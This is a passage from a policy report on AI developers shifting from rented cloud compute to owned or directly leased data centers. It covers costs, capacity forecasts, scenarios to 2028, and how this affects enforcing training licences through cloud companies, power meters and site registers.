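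| Yearly cost of 1 GW | Chips last six years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing equipment | $8.1 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Building and power connection | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Electricity | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| **Total if owned** | **About $10 billion** | **About $17 billion** |
| Rented at August 2025 prices | $13.8–16.6 billion | $13.8–16.6 billion |
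| Rented at May 2026 prices | $18.0–21.6 billion | $18.0–21.6 billion |

If the chips last six years, owning is cheaper than renting at either the 2025 or the 2026 price. If they last only three, owning costs slightly more than renting did in 2025 and somewhat less than it did in 2026. Using the middle of each range, the chips have to last about three and a half years for owning to be cheaper than renting at the 2025 price, and about two and a half years at the 2026 price.

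Chip life affects annual cost far more than the other inputs do. Cutting it from six years to three adds almost $7 billion a year, while doubling the price of electricity adds about $1 billion. Raising the interest rate on the chips from 6% to 8.5% adds about $650 million. The higher rate is what Anthropic pays on the part of its TPU debt that Broadcom doesn't support. Weak credit is therefore a bigger problem when lenders refuse to lend or demand a guarantor than when they charge a few extra percentage points of interest.

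The comparison overstates the advantage of owning because it leaves out a renter's ability to switch to newer chips when its contract ends. If chips keep improving by 30% a year, the same amount of compute will cost less than half as much after three years. A renter that paid $15.2 billion a year for the first three years and $6.9 billion a year for the next three would average about $11 billion a year, only a little more than the owner. But rental prices rose in 2026 because demand exceeded supply, and owning looks so attractive now partly because of that shortage, which may not last.

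The table also leaves out staff, repairs, taxes and idle time. Owning machines that are needed only two-thirds of the time costs about as much as renting them for just those hours at the middle 2025 price. Evercore estimates that SpaceX's capacity costs about $30 billion per gigawatt a year. At that price, owning is cheaper for a company that uses its site more than a third of the time. This may explain why Anthropic would rent from SpaceX to get through a shortage while arranging cheaper capacity for the long term.

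Talks in October between Anthropic and Nscale offer a rough check on the rental prices. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic'ten 45 milyar dolarlık yeni veri merkezi hamlesi*, relaying Reuters, describes the talks as covering a building with 460 megawatts of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. If the headline's $45 billion is the price of that building's capacity and the contract runs for five to seven years, Anthropic would pay $14 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt each year.

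### Forecasts of spending and capacity

In July 2026, OpenAI expected to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030, up from about $600 billion earlier in the year. Mint attributes the increase to new agreements with cloud companies, so the larger budget doesn't mean that OpenAI plans to own more. In 2025, OpenAI had spoken of $1.4 trillion, before Friar reassured investors with the $600 billion figure. Because the projection has moved so much in both directions, it is not a reliable guide to spending through 2030.

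OpenAI has internally forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, according to Epoch AI. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, capacity would have to grow about 2.5-fold in each of 2026 and 2027. Capacity tripled in each of the previous two years, so the forecast is plausible, but the delays at Abilene show how easily OpenAI could miss it.

Reports differ on how much computing capacity Anthropic plans to have. According to The Indian Express, two people with knowledge of the plans told The New York Times that the company would have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. The Information's figures for the same years, which Parekh cited, are about 40% higher. The investment analyst Peterson (2026) added up the company's deals and expected over 30 gigawatts by the end of the decade. That estimate assumes that Anthropic's suppliers finish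 everything they have announced.

Epoch AI concluded in an August 2026 study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Investors lent nearly $50 billion toward a plan that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. They arranged much of this lending before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026, which shows that they were willing to bet on its growth.

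But only $4.5 billion of that debt, or about 9%, came without support from Broadcom or Google. The study's conclusion therefore depends partly on how much those two companies are willing to guarantee, as Epoch AI itself acknowledges. Outside investors hold title under these leases, so easy financing of this kind would move developers toward direct leases and leave them owning very little.

Broadcom plans with Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, which would cost about $700 billion at the price of the plan's first deal. Anthropic's known leases cover about 4.5 of those gigawatts. Demand for the rest would have to come from OpenAI, other developers or new Anthropic orders, and 2028 is only two years away.

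After 2027, the supply of chips may limit growth whether developers rent or own, because a developer that buys its own chips still competes for the same supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and their compute keeps growing a third faster than the world's, they would use about 80% of it within five years. Before then, they would have to slow down, or chip makers and data center builders would have to build far faster.

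### Has the hyperscalers' share peaked?

Five hyperscalers owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been rising. Little published analysis addresses whether it will fall. An earlier Epoch AI post put the share at about two-thirds. Someone, apparently a reader, predicted in an unsigned remark under the post that this "will be a high water mark" but gave no reason.

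Dean's more detailed forecast is that Microsoft, Google and Amazon will each own 18% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027 and Meta will own 9%, for a total of 63% without Oracle. Oracle's share would add to that, so the forecast implies at most a modest fall from 71%.

A peak in hyperscalers' share of AI compute is plausible because investment vehicles, neoclouds and SpaceX are all buying chips on a large scale. But Epoch AI reports that hyperscalers have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. If their share falls, investors and smaller cloud companies will probably gain most of the difference, because OpenAI and Anthropic own so few chips.

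### An earlier forecast, checked against results

Dean's April 2025 compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progresses extremely fast, predicted that a leading AI company would start building its own data centers in late 2026 and 2027. The company would spend about $90 billion to acquire around 6% of the world's AI compute. Several of the forecast's predictions can now be compared with results.

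| Prediction | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold, of which about 16 million were running |
| Leading developer's compute spending, 2025 | $12.5–16 billion | OpenAI: $16.3 billion |
| Leading developer's compute spending, 2026 | $30–40 billion | OpenAI: about $50 billion planned |
| Leading developer's revenue, yearly rate | $50 billion by the end of 2026 | Anthropic: $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
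| xAI's new chips in 2025 | 1.3 million H100e | Only about 0.55 million in total at Colossus by the end of the year |
| Leading developer builds its own sites | From late 2026 | OpenAI acquired land in Georgia in 2026, but its power starts in 2028 |

Dean's forecast of the world's total compute was close, but it somewhat underestimated how fast spending and revenue would grow. The forecast for xAI was much too high, and it assumed that xAI would use all of its own compute instead of renting most of it out.

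Dean correctly predicted that frontier developers would decide to own compute, but was probably wrong about the timing. He expected the world to have 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, so a 6% share would be 6 million. OpenAI can't reach that because its campus has no power. Anthropic's first batch of leased TPUs comes closest, at about 2 million H100e, if those chips count as owned. Dean was right that leading developers would earn enough to build, but he didn't allow for how long it takes to get a site working.

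### What could slow construction

Developers have more trouble getting generators delivered than paying for them. Global orders for large turbines exceed 100 gigawatts, while factories can make an estimated 60 to 70, and American buyers wait six years on average, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*. Anthropic got 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators sooner by taking over another company's orders. It paid $2 billion per gigawatt, including installation. At that price, one gigawatt of generators would add only 4% to the cost of a $50 billion site.

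Grid connections and workers are also scarce. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers. In New York, TeraWulf competed for electricians with the builders of a football stadium. TeraWulf and Anthropic eventually asked the local union for traveling workers, at extra cost. Anthropic first wanted large sites, then accepted sites of 200 megawatts, and is now open to sites as small as 50 megawatts.

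These shortages affect cloud companies as well as developers. They favor whoever already has a power connection, usually a landlord, a former bitcoin miner or an established cloud company. A developer starting with an empty site has to wait behind everyone already in line.

Local opposition is growing. New York enacted the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers in 2026, and a Politico poll found that more Americans opposed than supported having a data center nearby, a reversal from six months earlier, according to Semafor. It isn't clear how the moratorium affects sites already under construction, such as TeraWulf's. In November, voters backed restrictions on data center construction in dozens of ballot measures, Shapero reports. Anthropic has told investors that permits, lawsuits and supply problems could delay its power connections, and that it may not get enough chips, according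 to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*.

Credit could tighten too. CoreWeave's shares dropped sharply in October 2026 because investors worried about its roughly $35 billion of debt. If lenders became as nervous about developers, projects would need larger guarantees, and Google and Broadcom already have tens of billions of dollars at risk.

Anthropic would have some protection because it expected to have $213 billion in cash and investments after its share offering. That would buy about 4 gigawatts of fully equipped sites outright but leave nothing for its other commitments, of which $70.7 billion is due in the year ending September 2027.

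A fall in demand would be the hardest problem to manage. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but Anthropic remains bound by its compute contracts (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Tom's Hardware calculates that its five largest deals with stated amounts will cost about $103 billion a year on average once delivered. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was running at $68 billion a year. Revenue grew by 45% that quarter, according to thezvi, so the gap could close quickly, but only if growth continues.

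Lower demand could raise the share of compute that a developer leases directly. Anthropic would presumably drop its most flexible and expensive capacity first, including SpaceX's, while its five-year chip leases and 20-year building leases continued. It would also sign fewer new leases, but that would affect its capacity later.

### Three scenarios for the end of 2028

Construction dates limit how much can change by the end of 2028. Project Camellia can't raise OpenAI's owned share until its power supply starts in 2028. If Georgia Power delivered the 3.2 gigawatts in five equal yearly steps, the campus would have 640 megawatts by the end of that year. OpenAI would also need a finished building and its own chips to put in it.

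The scenarios cover OpenAI and Anthropic, because the other three frontier developers already own most of the compute they use. Each scenario assumes the two companies have 30 gigawatts between them. Anthropic's half is based on The Information's figure of more than 15 gigawatts for 2028, and OpenAI's half assumes modest growth from 12 gigawatts in 2027. "Direct lease" includes chips leased from investment vehicles. "Owned" means the developer has title to both the chips and the building.

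| Scenario | What would have to happen | Cloud | Direct lease | Owned | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cloud | All of Anthropic's 4.5 GW of leased TPUs and OpenAI's first 0.8 GW in Ohio are running, and the developers operate the machines | 82% | 18% | 0% | 75% |
| Mostly direct lease | Broadcom's platform delivers 12 GW to the two companies, AMD supplies 2 GW to Anthropic, and OpenAI operates 1.8 GW in Ohio and Milam County | 47% | 53% | 0% | 20% |
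| Substantial ownership | The two companies acquire 6 GW of sites and chips, mostly by buying data centers that already have power | 62% | 18% | 20% | 5% |

The probabilities are judgments, not model outputs. "Mostly cloud" is the most likely scenario because it assumes that every direct project in it finishes on time. If the cloud companies fell behind and the two developers had only 20 gigawatts in total, the same direct leases would still make up about 27%. Adding the AMD chips and the lease of up to 1 gigawatt that Anthropic discussed with the developer majority-owned by Apollo would still leave direct leases below half.

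Investors would have to finance chips much faster than they have so far for direct leases to overtake the cloud. Epoch AI expects the first Broadcom vehicle to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027, for less than a gigawatt of capacity. At the same price per gigawatt, the 12 gigawatts in this scenario would require about $420 billion by the end of 2028.

The 6 gigawatts in the third scenario would cost about $300 billion at $50 billion per gigawatt. New construction couldn't provide most of that capacity in time, so the companies would have to take over landlords or buy working data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic could raise some of the money by selling shares, but owners with scarce power connections would ask high prices.

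The result also depends on how one treats Anthropic's option to buy its first batch of TPUs for $95. If ownership is judged by control and the later leases have similar terms, all 4.5 gigawatts of leased TPUs might count as Anthropic's. In the first scenario, 15% of compute would then be on chips that a developer effectively owns but keeps in someone else's buildings.

### Signs to watch

The first evidence will come in early 2027, when the non-cancellable periods in Anthropic's SpaceX contract apparently end. If Anthropic gives notice and River Bend opens on schedule in the spring, Anthropic's direct sites will have begun to replace cloud capacity. If Anthropic keeps or extends the contract, either demand still exceeds supply or the direct sites are late.

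OpenAI's choice of partner in Georgia matters more than further announcements of computing capacity, because it will show whether OpenAI plans to run the machines there itself. The company's prospectus, when it appears, should also show whether it has ordered chips in its own name.

The most useful indicator of whether Anthropic is moving toward ownership is its spending on property and equipment, which was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. Substantial ownership would raise this to tens of billions of dollars a year. If leases grew rapidly while this spending stayed small, that would fit the direct-lease scenario. Cheap loans without a guarantor would remove one obstacle to ownership.

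Rental prices for older chips will show whether owning still makes financial sense. If three-year-old Blackwells still rent for most of their original rental price in 2028, developers that bought or leased them for the long term will have saved a lot of money. If the rental price has fallen by more than half, as the historical rate of improvement implies, developers will have less reason to leave the cloud.

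## What happens to enforcement through operators when developers run their own sites?

When a developer runs its own data center, no outside company keeps detailed records of its training runs or can refuse to carry them out. A regulator can still learn about the training by ordering the developer to hand over its records, but it then relies on the company it is supposed to be checking. Direct leases cause much of the same problem, because the landlord that replaces the cloud company usually knows little about what its tenant is computing.

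### What the original proposals asked of cloud companies

Egan and Heim modeled their 2023 proposal on the rules for American banks, which have to verify who their customers are, find out who ultimately owns them and report suspicious activity. The cloud version would apply to any customer that used enough compute to train a leading model. The cloud company would also ask in general terms what the compute was for and watch for changes in use, for example if a customer that had said it would run finished models seemed to be training a new one.

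The threshold would be a total number of arithmetic operations. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so they can estimate this total from billing records without looking at the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggested automatic warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without completing the identity checks, the cloud company would end that customer's access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more.

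Heim and colleagues gave cloud companies four roles in 2024 and assessed whether they could perform them with existing technology.

| Role | What the cloud company does | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft | Adequate against opportunistic attackers, but not against well-funded experts |
| Record keeper | Stores information about customers and their usage | High, since companies already do this for billing and maintenance |
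| Verifier | Confirms the customer's identity, the type of work and the amount of compute | Likely for large training runs, but not for details such as the training data |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off service | High for a whole account, but not for one particular model |

The evidence for the verifier role is promising but limited. Six cloud companies told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they often already collect the kind of technical data needed to classify a customer's work. In one experiment, software identified with 95% accuracy which of ten types of AI model a machine was running. But researchers in this field have mostly tested on workloads they created themselves, and real customers' work varies more. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

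Both papers covered developers that own their data centers. Egan and Heim thought most developers would find it impractical to build their own. They said it "could be desirable" for large technology companies to monitor their internal use and keep records, but left the details to later research. They also thought the government would probably need new legal authority to require such monitoring and record-keeping.

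Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to cover in-house compute too, but recognized that they would be weaker there. When the cloud company and the developer are the same firm, or have close financial ties, they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting." Heim and colleagues suggested outside scrutiny, a whistleblower program, and eventually rules to keep cloud companies sufficiently independent of their customers. Such independence rules can't help at an owner-operated site unless the government makes the company separate its data centers from its AI lab.

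### What American rules require

The US government took up part of the idea in January 2024, when the Commerce Department published a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*, cloud companies would also have to report any transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that could result in a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

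The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not yet enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Companies objected to its cost, and some warned that honest developers would move to foreign cloud providers to avoid the checks, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*.

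The rule has also lost part of its legal basis. Its identity checks came from a 2021 executive order on cyberattacks, and its duty to report AI training came from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, according to a presidential notice on GovInfo. The 2021 order seems to remain in force, so the government could still finish the identity rule without the AI reporting.

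Neither part would have made cloud companies check OpenAI or Anthropic, because both developers are American. Under the Biden order, American developers had to report their own large training runs directly to the government, even when a cloud company ran their machines.

In November 2026, the government introduced a check through data center operators, but its purpose is export control. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data center that gives companies from China and other listed countries access to more than a set amount of compute. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

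The supplier must find out how a foreign data center checks its customers and keep a record of the answer. If the data center doesn't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before selling the chips. Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

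The rule also covers chips already in place, so a foreign data center's owner or operator must get permission if the site later begins serving a listed company. Because the rule covers compute provided "to or for" such a company, a Chinese developer probably couldn't avoid it by running a foreign site itself. The obligation is tied to the chips, whereas the 2024 proposal depended on a cloud company having a customer.

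Congress may go further and give the Commerce Department, which had not treated cloud service as an export, power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do so by 369 to 22 in January 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. The bill and the new rule both target foreign users, so neither would create a check on American developers that train models at home.

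### A licence check on a 29-day training run

Suppose a new law required a licence for any training run of at least 10^26 operations, the scale at which the Biden order's reporting rules applied. A developer plans a run of exactly that size on 100,000 H100s. Each chip can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the run achieves 40% of that speed on average:

100,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 3.96 × 10^19 operations per second

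10^26 ÷ (3.96 × 10^19) ≈ 2.53 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The run uses about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 each. The cluster draws about 145 megawatts, based on Epoch AI's estimate of power per H100.

If a developer rents the cluster from a cloud company, the company can check for a licence before the training run begins. Few companies have 100,000 connected chips to spare, so the developer has to negotiate with sales staff, who can ask for the licence before signing a contract.

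The cloud company also knows how many chips it has assigned to the developer and for how long, but it can't tell from its bills that the run achieves only 40% of the chips' top speed. If the company assumes full speed, its running total reaches 10^26 after 12 days, with warnings at 50% and 80% on about days 6 and 9. If it measures actual use, the total reaches 10^26 on day 29, with warnings on about days 15 and 23. Assuming full speed overstates how much computation the customer has done, but it gives the company an early reason to ask questions.

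A cloud company can use the pattern of activity to confirm that a developer is training a model. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy and moves data between them in regular patterns, while exchanging little with the internet. If the developer has no licence, the cloud company can close the developer's account and stop the run.

The developer might then try to finish the training with another cloud company, or plan from the start to do half with each. Neither company would see a total of 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that cloud companies also monitor how fast each customer could compute. A customer with 100,000 H100s can cross the threshold within a month, so the company can flag that customer on the first day.

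Under a direct lease, the same information is divided among several companies. The landlord knows its tenant, but the tenant may not be the developer. At River Bend in Louisiana, for example, Fluidstack is the tenant and Anthropic will use the chips. The company that sells or leases the chips knows how many it delivered, and the landlord knows how much electricity the site uses. Only the developer, and perhaps a maintenance contractor, can see what the machines are doing.

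A landlord could stop an unlicensed training run by cutting the power, but that would also shut down everything else in the building. Under an ordinary lease, the lack of an AI licence is unlikely to be grounds for doing so. A company that leases out the chips can normally act only if the developer misses payments. A law could let either company intervene, but someone would first have to tell it that the run was unlicensed.

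At an owner-operated site, such as Colossus 2 when SpaceX trains Grok 5 there, the developer does everything the cloud company would have done. It can see more than a cloud company could, including the training data and safety test results. But if it starts training without a licence, no outside company receives a warning on day 6 or day 15.

| Question | Cloud cluster | Direct lease | Owner-operated site |
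|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the customer? | Cloud company | Landlord and chip lessor, although the tenant may be an intermediary | There is no separate customer |
| Who counts the chips? | Cloud company | Developer; chip seller or lessor at delivery | Developer; chip seller at delivery |
| Who sees the load? | Cloud company, in outline; developer, in full | Developer, perhaps with a contractor; landlord sees total power | Developer; utility sees total power |
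| Who can stop the run? | Cloud company or developer | Developer; landlord by cutting power | Developer; utility by cutting power |

The Biden order tried to make owner-operated sites visible by requiring companies to report large computing clusters, whoever used them. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second. The cluster in this example reaches 9.89 × 10^19 at 16-bit speed, so it would have fallen just below the threshold, but the H100's faster 8-bit mode would have put it well above. Heim and colleagues had warned that the rule would miss some clusters capable of training frontier models.

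### Why landlords and lenders see less than cloud companies

A cloud company collects detailed data because it sells computing time and has to keep the machines working. Heim and colleagues divide this data into five kinds:

- the customer's identity and payment details;
- the hardware it uses and for how many hours;
- power use and network traffic across the cluster;
- how busy each chip and its memory are;
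- the customer's code and data.

Cloud companies already collect the first three. Some collect the fourth as well, but they normally can't inspect the fifth.

A landlord sells space, power and cooling. It needs to know who its tenant is and how much electricity each part of the building uses, but it doesn't need access to the servers or the network between them. It therefore has the first of the five kinds of data and part of the third.

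Electricity use alone is a poor measure of compute, because newer chips do more computation per watt. A landlord that knew which chips the tenant had could make a better estimate, but it still wouldn't know how efficiently the tenant used them.

Power data might reveal more about the type of work. Heim and colleagues cite experiments in which software classified computing jobs from power use alone, about as accurately as methods that use more data. A landlord with good meters might be able to tell a month of steady training from the changing demand of a service with millions of users. But one building may run both at once, and the developer could disguise the pattern by sacrificing some performance. It would be risky to base a licence check on this method without testing it at real sites.

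Lenders are further from the machines than the landlord is. They study the developer's finances and contracts, and if the chips are collateral, they will want an accurate count, so they may know the number of chips better than the landlord does. But they have little reason to ask which model the developer is training, and stopping a training run could reduce the income that repays the loan.

The difference between a landlord and a cloud company is less clear when a contractor works on the machines, as Fluidstack may do for Anthropic's TPUs. If its staff can see how busy the chips are, Fluidstack could keep many of the records that a cloud company would. A licensing law could impose the same duties on any company with administrator access, whether it calls itself a cloud provider, a contractor or a landlord. But the law would also have to protect a contractor from losing its contract for reporting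 a client.

### How much does an independent check matter?

The case against relying on owner-operators is that when a developer runs its own site, enforcement loses both a record the developer didn't write and a company that can refuse service before a run begins. The developer then controls all the evidence. To hide a run on rented machines, a developer has to deceive the cloud company or persuade it to help, and the cloud company has its own billing records and employees and could face its own penalties.

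A cloud company can also act faster than a regulator, because it can withhold compute as soon as it finds that the developer has no licence. When the developer runs its own site, a regulator has to discover the run, issue an order and make sure the developer obeys, all within 29 days in this example. It would have less time at larger sites. A run using all of the roughly 1.1 million H100e at Colossus 2 in mid-2026, at the same efficiency, would reach 10^26 operations in less than three days.

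Google and Meta have never faced customer checks on their use of their own machines. At the end of 2025, customer checks could have covered only the compute that developers rented, about half of the frontier total. A licensing system that depended on cloud companies would also have been unfair, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced outside checks and Google would not. That is a good reason to build a system that covers everyone. It would still be harmful for OpenAI and Anthropic to leave the cloud, because outside checks could then cover even less compute.

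Cloud companies were also less independent of developers than the original proposals required. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all hold stakes in developers they supply. A cloud company with no shares in a developer may still depend on it for sales, as SpaceX does on Anthropic, and would lose that income if it refused to serve the developer over a missing licence.

Banking suggests that penalties can at least partly overcome this conflict of interest. Egan and Heim note that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, while regulators made no effort to enforce them. Banks too had commercial reasons to keep their customers happy, but their reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. A fine of that size would be negligible for a company with a cloud contract worth more than $100 billion, so the penalties would have to be far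 larger.

Some cloud companies, such as SpaceX and Google, compete with their customers. They have less reason than a passive investor to help Anthropic hide a run, but they could use a licence check as an excuse to delay a rival or learn about its plans. The law would need to limit what they could ask and give the customer a quick way to appeal.

One advantage of owner-operators for a regulator is that they are easy to find. Much of the work in a customer check is finding out who is behind an account, especially if a buyer uses shell companies or splits its order among several suppliers. A company that runs a campus with hundreds of megawatts of computing can't easily hide its identity. A regulator could license the company, attach conditions to the site and send inspectors, who might even see code and data that privacy rules prevent a cloud company from seeing.

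But knowing who owns a campus doesn't reveal what is running there. The 100,000 H100s in the example provide less than a tenth as much compute as Colossus 2 had in mid-2026, so an unlicensed run could go on for a month alongside legitimate work. To detect it, inspectors would need to arrive during the run or have records that the developer couldn't alter. The regulator would have to get that evidence from other checkpoints, such as chip sales or the hardware itself.

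These replies weaken the claim that self-built data centers are destroying an existing system of enforcement. The United States never required cloud companies to check its leading developers. When developers run their own data centers, lawmakers lose the option of enforcing a future licensing law through cloud companies, though that option was already incomplete.

### Losing independence and losing visibility

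When a developer runs its own site, the main loss is independent verification. The developer has all the facts about a training run, but no outsider can confirm the most important ones. Losing visibility is a different problem, in which a regulator can't put together an accurate account of the run, even if honest outside companies hold parts of the evidence.

Renting from many suppliers can mean that each one sees less of a developer's computing, even though the suppliers remain independent of the developer. Each of Anthropic's cloud suppliers, for example, sees only its own share of the company's computing. Training one model across several suppliers' sites would be difficult because their chips differ and connections between sites are slower than those within a site. But a developer could move a partly trained model from one supplier to the next.

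Cloud companies could find such runs by sharing information, but American antitrust law may restrict this because they are competitors. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. That would help expose a customer hiding behind separate accounts. For a well-known customer such as Anthropic, the cloud companies would also have to share usage totals or report them to the regulator.

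| Arrangement | Visibility | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cloud or dedicated cluster, one supplier | Good for chips and load; poor for code and data | Present, but weaker if the cloud company owns shares in the developer |
| Several cloud suppliers | Divided among the suppliers unless they share or report totals | Present |
| Direct lease, including chips leased from a vehicle | Divided among landlord, lessor, contractor and developer | Present for power and chip numbers; mostly absent for the load |
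| Fully owned site | Potentially complete, if the law requires reports and inspections | Limited to outsiders such as the utility and chip seller |

Reporting rules can restore visibility in all of these arrangements, but at an owner-operated site the developer would write the reports. Restoring independence there requires an outsider with access to the machines or to evidence that the developer doesn't control.

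A cloud check could miss a developer's largest training runs even if the developer rents most of its compute. Cloud companies will probably still supply most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute at the end of 2028, but a developer could serve its customers from the cloud and train its largest models on machines it runs itself. It would need only one suitable site to do this. If River Bend's 245 megawatts power the same TPUs as Anthropic's first leased batch, and those are TPUv7s, the campus will have nearly 500,000 H100e. At the efficiency assumed in the example, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about six days.

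## Which other checkpoints could an AI licence rely on?

When a developer runs its own data center, no single checkpoint can do everything a cloud company could. Chip sales and power use can show a regulator which sites are big enough for a frontier training run, but not what those sites are used for. Researchers have started to recognize training from outside by measuring electricity use, though so far only in simulations and on single machines. To stop a run, a regulator would need legal power over the developer, and no American law yet requires a licence to train a model.

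### Laws that follow the developer

The EU and three American states regulate the company that develops a model, so it matters little who owns the data center. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. California's SB 53 applies above 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois SB 315 also apply to developers.

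None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before it starts training. They also rely on the developer to count its own computing operations.

Several bills in Congress are stricter. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a model without taking part in federal testing. This amounts to a licence to deploy, which would come too late to prevent a model from being trained.

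A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes closer to licensing training. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that it would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the rules, and developers would then need its approval to deploy advanced systems. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison but says the bill is unlikely to pass. The bill was still in committee after the November elections.

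The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organizations, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The office of its co-author, Representative Lori Trahan, said the bill would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. Trahan has since been reworking the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

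Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that an earlier draft from June would give licensed auditors full access to a developer's records, staff and systems every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. At that maximum, a violation lasting the whole 29-day training run described earlier would cost $29 million, about a fifth of the cost of the compute, so a developer in a hurry might choose to pay the fine.

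### Finding large sites

A regulator could require every data center above a certain power capacity to register. The United States has no such register for AI sites, now that the Biden order's reporting rule for large clusters is gone. The nearest current proposal is Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill, which would make data centers disclose their emissions, energy use and water use (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The bill's purpose is environmental, and it would not reveal who trains models at a site.

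The registration threshold would have to fall as chips improve. A site with 10 megawatts of IT power can run about 6,900 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would need about 14 months to perform 10^26 operations. The same site filled with GB200s would need about eight months. A developer could also split a run among several sites, each just below the threshold.

Satellite images and utility records could help a regulator find unregistered sites, as Cleanview used images to follow construction at Abilene. A building of that size is hard to hide, but a developer can conceal its involvement by buying the land through another company, as OpenAI allegedly did in Georgia. A register would therefore need to record the company that will use the chips as well as the legal owner. Utility records also miss electricity from a site's own gas plant.

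Ordinary electricity records are only weak evidence of what the machines are doing. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) explains that a training run can keep thousands of accelerators near full power for days or months, so hour by hour it looks like a steady industrial load. But a busy inference service might look much the same on an hourly bill.

### Can a power meter recognize training?

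A faster meter might do better, because the chips in a large training run work in step. They calculate for part of a second, then draw less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, making the whole building's power use rise and fall slightly.

The rhythm of power use during training drifts because every cycle waits for the slowest chip, and heat or faulty hardware can change that chip's speed. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) borrowed a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes. They tested it on five-minute recordings of simulated power use. When the operator wasn't trying to hide the training, the method caught at least 96% of training runs and wrongly flagged 1% of inference recordings. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, far more than a utility needs for billing.

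Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding a run. The only one that worked was to vary the work in each cycle by extreme amounts. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, the method also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. If the same were true of the 29-day run, it would take 8 to 15 weeks on the same chips.

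These results come from a simulated data center, where the training run used 90% of the power that went to AI work. At Colossus 2, a run on 100,000 H100s would be a far smaller part of the load, and the rhythm of its power use could be much harder to detect among other jobs.

A meter also can't show whether a training run is licensed, and Kimpson and colleagues note that other work with a similar cycle would set it off. A meter would be most useful at a site where the operator has promised not to do any training. At a campus where a developer trains models every day, inspectors would still need to know which run they were looking at.

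### Checks at the chip

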